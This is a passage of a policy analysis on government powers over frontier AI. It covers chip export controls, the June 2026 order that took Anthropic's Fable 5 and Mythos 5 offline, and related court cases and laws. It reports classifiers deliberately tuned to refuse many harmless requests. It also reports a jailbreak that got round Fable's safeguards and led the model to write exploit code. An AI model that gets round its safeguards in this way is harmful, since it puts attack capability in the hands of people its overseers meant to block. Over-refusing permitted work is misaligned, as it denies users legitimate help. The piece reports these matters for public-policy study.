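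The lag differs by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity but only matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Wang puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind American ones.

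The gap also shows no clear upward trend. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Critics of the controls could argue that four years of restrictions have achieved nothing, and supporters could argue that China would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. The figures can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

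Open-weight models are also a poor proxy for Chinese models. American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford, yet the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Chip controls can't explain that lag, but it may exist because the richest American developers keep their best models closed. Some Chinese companies also keep models closed, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

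In written testimony to a congressional committee on China, Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without any controls, American companies would have bought far more chips than their Chinese competitors.

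Other factors make the gap look smaller than the chip shortage alone would suggest. One is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese developers would stay a steady few months behind if they kept copying each new American model. The think tank campaigns for a harder line on China, and published research and departing employees could produce a similar pattern. But if distillation explains even part of why the gap is small, the controls may be holding back Chinese research more than the test scores suggest. Benchmarks also don't measure the capacity to serve customers, which is a major use of compute. A company with few chips may train an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to many people.

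### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls say they have given American developers more time. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on the competition in 2028 that democracies can secure a commanding lead if they tighten restrictions on compute and distillation now. According to The Decoder, the paper also cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total compute at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, but the independent estimates of Huawei's output are similar. There is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's compute, but only weak evidence of how many months this has delayed its developers.

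Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they had pushed China to develop its own chips. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but his argument has some merit. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei, whose engineers then learn from customers' complaints. Huawei also brought forward parts of its chip plans in September 2026.

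However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei is limited more by production than by demand. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese versions until after 2030, and they think Huawei will stay around four years behind Nvidia in both performance and output until then. The chip controls therefore helped Huawei find customers that the machine controls made it hard to supply. This makes the self-reliance argument a stronger objection to restricting chips than to restricting machines, and it carries more weight over fifteen years than over five.

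Others blame the reversals. Chips already in Chinese data centres stay there when the United States tightens its controls again, so a year of loose enforcement can undo part of several years of strict enforcement. The H20 order also gave China a reason to avoid Nvidia and pursue self-reliance, and the US government then offered Chinese buyers a better chip. The United States still has seven to nine times as much compute as China, so it would be too strong to say that the reversals destroyed the controls' value. But a government should want each order to last if it expects its rival to prepare for the next one.

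By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that they could lag by up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

### Why the effect takes years

An is-informed letter can stop a seller well within the 110-day convention for a fast constraint, but no chip control so far has clearly slowed AI training that quickly. The controls reduce the flow of new chips, while developers keep training on the chips they already own, which work for years.

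DeepSeek shows how long the delay can be. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. BIS had stopped sales of the H800 fourteen months before the release. The final training run took less than two months, so even a strict ban in autumn 2023 left DeepSeek enough time and chips to train the model.

Bogaart and colleagues found that the amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a developer that can get no new chips would keep about 76 per cent of its original share of the world's compute after 110 days, 40 per cent after a year and 16 per cent after two years. In practice, some chips get past the controls, so the share falls more slowly. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips.

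Rented compute is different because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer within minutes. The limit in the November 2026 rule is low enough to matter, since DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have been almost three times the limit. If operators comply, some Chinese developers could lose much of their compute by spring 2027, much faster than any earlier control has worked.

But a government can use this kind of leverage only while foreign developers depend on data centres it can influence. A Chinese company cut off once will probably buy whatever chips Huawei can supply, which Washington cannot switch off.

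## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States had used export controls for years to limit who could buy AI chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first explicit limit the US government had placed on the release of a frontier model. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

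### Trouble over Mythos, and a voluntary review

The dispute began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public and gave it first to 12 American companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws.

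Foreign governments and companies soon wanted access too. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave US officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the officials approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

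On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version reportedly set this period at 90 days, but officials shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

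Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An article in the online law journal Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

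### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times, and the government did not object.

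Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios.

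Reports differ about Friday's deadline, mainly because the government made two separate demands. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic kept both models online. The formal order came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic later said it took effect immediately. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

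The order was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

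American customers could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic, which described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disconnect everyone to obey the order that evening.

The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, while China's regulators took ten days after Jack Ma's speech to suspend Ant's listing. In both cases officials had thought about the target beforehand, and the US officials also had a tool that needed no new rule. The government learned of the jailbreak from a company that both invested in Anthropic and sold its models, on a call about another subject.

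The speed of Anthropic's compliance is also hard to reconcile with Mann's view that democracies are weak against dominant groups. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it publicly disagreed with the order, yet it obeyed the same evening. Anthropic may have been easier to restrain because it was isolated. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Altman, who heads its main rival, said nothing publicly about the dispute. An order covering every frontier developer at once might have met more resistance.

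### What the bypass showed

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's account the next day. He said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Officials feared that dangerous cyber capabilities would reach people who should not have them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

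Concern about China was reportedly another motive (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*), but the evidence for it is thin. The report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

Anthropic says the technique led Fable to identify a few minor, known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind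 of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's claim that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic named competitors' models that other people could test, while the government published no technical evidence. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it chose who saw the report.

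The government had a better case for worrying about Fable in general. Anthropic had warned that releasing Mythos could have severe consequences, and it accepted that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The public version depended on its safeguards, and outsiders found a gap in them within two days of the launch. Albergotti (2026) concluded in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if Mythos was such a risk, Fable might be one too.

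Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government could apply to such cases. It could ask whether a model lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools already allow. By that standard, Amazon's findings gave the government little reason to restrict Fable. Or it could restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. This second standard would cover nearly every frontier model, but it has two advantages. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. Officials also wouldn't need to know what every other model can do.

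An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This sounds like a capability limit, but officials did not publish one, so other developers could only guess what it was.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June. They were due to meet the Commerce Department the next day and also planned to meet the CIA and the White House science adviser, according to Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, failing that, a change of attitude at Anthropic might be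 the solution.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government shut down a model that its own testers considered well protected.

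On Friday 26 June Lutnick partly relented. A new letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also restored access for foreign nationals who worked for those institutions or for Anthropic. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The letter did not release Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

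Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

| Date | Event | Access to Fable 5 | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Order and shutdown | No customers | No customers |
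| 26 June | Partial release | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Order withdrawn | No customers until the next day | US institutions, with talks on wider access |
| 1 July | Fable returns | Public | US institutions, with talks on wider access |

In return, the government got a repaired safeguard and Anthropic's promise to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June records a commitment to work with the government on "releases", which gave officials a part in decisions that Anthropic had previously made on its own.

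### The legal basis

*The Law of Stop* found no stated legal basis for the unpublished letter of 12 June, but the law firm Mayer Brown identified two in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). According to the firm, Lutnick relied first on Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

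The other basis was Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS send is-informed letters about items that the regulations already cover. To send one, BIS has to find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

To use these powers against Fable and Mythos, the government had to treat a model as something export law controls. The law covers goods, software and technology, and it defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter does not identify any item that Fable or Mythos is needed to make or use. BIS's January 2025 framework covered model weights, which people can copy and take abroad. Mayer Brown thinks the June letter may be the first time the department has treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source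 code, as controlled technology.

The government also had to treat using a model as exporting it. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send requests over the internet and get answers back. BIS had written in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the agency's website when Mayer Brown wrote. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not yet have that power.

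Finally, the government had to justify a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to fears about foreign intelligence services. But the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, and the firm finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order might also have raised a constitutional problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

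No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises Legion's argument that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, among others. The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

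The government could therefore send a similar letter on the same grounds at any time, and the recipient would know no more about its legality than Anthropic did. A legally doubtful order can still work if the government needs it for only a few weeks, because the government can get what it wants and withdraw the order before a court rules.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began with about 20 partners, and the government approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman announced the change on social media, calling it "bad news".

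The government had not ordered OpenAI to cooperate. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, Fortune (2026) reported. It had been showing its next model to officials for about a month, and this work began before the action against Anthropic, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order therefore cannot explain why OpenAI first consulted the government, but it may well explain why, two weeks after seeing what could happen to a developer that refused, OpenAI accepted stricter limits than it had expected. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

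Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government cleared a broad launch after further testing, and that OpenAI announced it on 7 July. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners did. The delay was short, about an eighth of the 110 days it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double, but officials had obtained it with only a request.

### Did voluntary review become licensing?

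The executive order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to go through a draft, which the White House had no plans to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that nobody could regulate such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

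The framework was still secret in mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the government would review their models.

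Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No statute explicitly gives it that role. The think tank sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that might decline to take part.

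People on both sides of the dispute described the effect similarly. One person familiar with the matter told Axios within a day that the letter had created a de facto licensing regime, because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers refused to join, but after June refusing looked much riskier. Google, for example, gave the government one of its cyber models before release in July.

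The argument goes too far if it treats all cooperation as forced. OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with government testers before June, and Anthropic wants a legal power to block unsafe releases. The administration also did not break the letter of its own executive order, because Lutnick used a different law. Still, a company that faces penalties for releasing a model without official approval is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It may be worse off, because a licensing law would normally set out the standard and allow an appeal.

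The order's critics held a range of political views. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited regulation with its warnings but called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this power to favour allies or demand changes to what models say, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

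### Allies lose access

The order treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of China. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over Mythos before Anthropic offered it access in early June. According to Chatham House, the EU lost that access within days. Organisations abroad that had been using Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems also had to stop.

Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. G7 leaders met in France the following week and discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced AI. Amodei urged them not to "splinter" over regulation.

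Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". The government had been loosening its controls on chip sales to China while it cut off close allies from a model that helped them defend themselves. The order also contradicted a memorandum on AI and national security that Trump had signed on 5 June, in which he told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, the government made Anthropic disable a system that America's allies depended on.

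The dispute over the South Korean company helps explain why officials distrusted Anthropic's foreign partners, but it hardly justifies a ban on all of them. Officials had already approved 111 organisations for Mythos, so they could probably have exempted those organisations from the start and cut off the rest. When they allowed exceptions on 26 June, they chose only American institutions. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Anthropic was still negotiating wider foreign access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned.

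The ban matters for safety as well as diplomacy. Chatham House points out that it covered AI safety institutes outside the United States, which study what new models can do. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If governments ever had to agree on a halt, they would need shared evidence of the danger, and the order made that evidence harder to collect.

### Public use stopped, training did not

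The order stopped the public from using two models for less than three weeks. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online. According to Anthropic, anyone could have repeated the task in Amazon's report with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

The restriction on foreign staff came closest to slowing development. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals who need its models for their work. On the first night, Albergotti wrote that applying such a rule to every developer might make it illegal to build frontier models at all, because so many of the people who build them are foreigners. If a model counts as controlled technology, an engineer may also need a licence to show an unfinished version to a Canadian colleague. After two weeks, the government exempted Anthropic's staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic's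 accounts of the episode give no estimate of how much work it lost.

The letter did not forbid training. Throughout the 18 days, Anthropic could keep its data centres running, and its American researchers could use both models to work on the next ones.

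## Legal powers to block the training or release of an AI model

The June order cut customers off from two models but let Anthropic keep training, partly because the order relied on export-control law, which governs who may receive a technology. A government needs another legal basis to keep a model from everyone, limit its use inside the company or stop work on the next one. No US statute clearly gives the president these powers over a private AI developer. Officials would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, most likely one on economic emergencies, defence production or government purchasing.

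### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is probably the fastest of these powers. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions, which can take effect within hours and without a hearing.

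IEEPA could stop a developer from serving foreign customers, much as the June order did. The law could stop training only if the government found a foreign interest in the developer's chips, data centres or weights. Officials might point to foreign investors, but it would be a big step to treat an American company's research as foreign property because a foreign fund owns some of its shares. The emergency also has to come largely from abroad. The threat of Chinese hackers stealing a model might qualify, but the risk of its developer losing control of it in California probably would not.

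Congress also exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA, which helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Trump ordered the ban in August 2020, and a federal judge blocked it in late September, hours before new downloads were due to stop. An AI developer would presumably argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which suggests the justices are reluctant to find sweeping powers in the act's general wording.

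In 2024 Congress passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously the following January. TikTok went offline for about half a day. The new law had solved the legal problem, but the government no longer wanted to use it, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after taking office.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

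Officials might be able to restrict training indirectly by using the power to allocate facilities. Within days, they could issue an order claiming a data centre's chips for defence work, which would leave the developer fewer to train on. But Congress wrote the act to increase industrial output, so a court would probably be sceptical of an order whose real purpose was to leave chips idle.

The best-known precedent for an improvised seizure failed in court, although it did not rest on this act. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so. The government had controlled the mills for most of that time, which is about half the 110-day doubling time for AI progress. An unlawful halt could therefore last long enough to matter, but not long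 enough to deal with a prolonged danger.

The Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but it wanted the company to supply more AI to the military, with fewer restrictions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can normally choose its suppliers, but two laws go further and let it exclude a company as a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 covers the Defense Department's national security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 could apply to all federal contracts. Lawfare, a website on national security law, identified only one publicly reported use of either law before the Pentagon used them against Anthropic.

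The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

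In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on the use of data about Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

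On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury and several other departments followed within days.

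A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote the four-page justification afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. Under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic's challenge to Section 3252 and the two announcements went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

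Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and that the Pentagon had not shown such a risk. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then conceded that this was not its real concern and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

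The D.C. Circuit deferred far more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

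Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the sort of danger the statute lets officials exclude, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

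Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it may not make its contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

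The designation hurt Anthropic's business but did not stop its main activity. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and it told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Yet its valuation rose, and it announced Mythos on 7 April while the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was in force. Procurement powers do not cover public release, internal use or training. A government could still use them as leverage by telling a developer to pause or lose its contracts, but this works only on companies that need the government's business.

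The rulings also suggest how courts would treat a real halt. Lin objected mainly that officials had announced their decision before collecting evidence, changed their reasons later and attacked the company's opinions. A government that had tested a model, recorded the results and given the developer even a day to answer would avoid most of these problems. The D.C. Circuit's rulings suggest that judges may defer to national security claims even when the evidence is disputed. That court took 200 days to decide, almost two doublings, and the designation stayed in force throughout.

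### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has something closer to a purpose-built power. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

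The act is strictest about models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, including through access to its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

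The procedure is likely to take weeks or months. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and it gives regulators little power over a model that a company uses only internally. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider dangers that arise during development, but an American developer that objected to an order could leave the European market and continue training at home. The Commission can therefore protect Europeans much better from a dangerous product than from an accident in a foreign laboratory.

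### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to take ChatGPT offline in Italy. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in the country. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

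OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The regulator got changes from a foreign company in about four weeks, but ChatGPT stayed online elsewhere and OpenAI's research continued.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. They compared output on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, by more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location, which probably explains at least part of the recovery.

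A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The size of the economic effect is therefore uncertain, and GitHub records only part of what programmers do. The evidence that Italians got round the block is more useful here. They could do so because ChatGPT was still running abroad, whereas nobody could get round Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 by pretending to be in another country.

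### Proposals for new US powers

Several American proposals would replace these improvised measures with a legal power designed for AI. They differ most in whether the government acts before or after something goes wrong.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | A "loss-of-control scenario" | Department of Homeland Security | Models already in operation |
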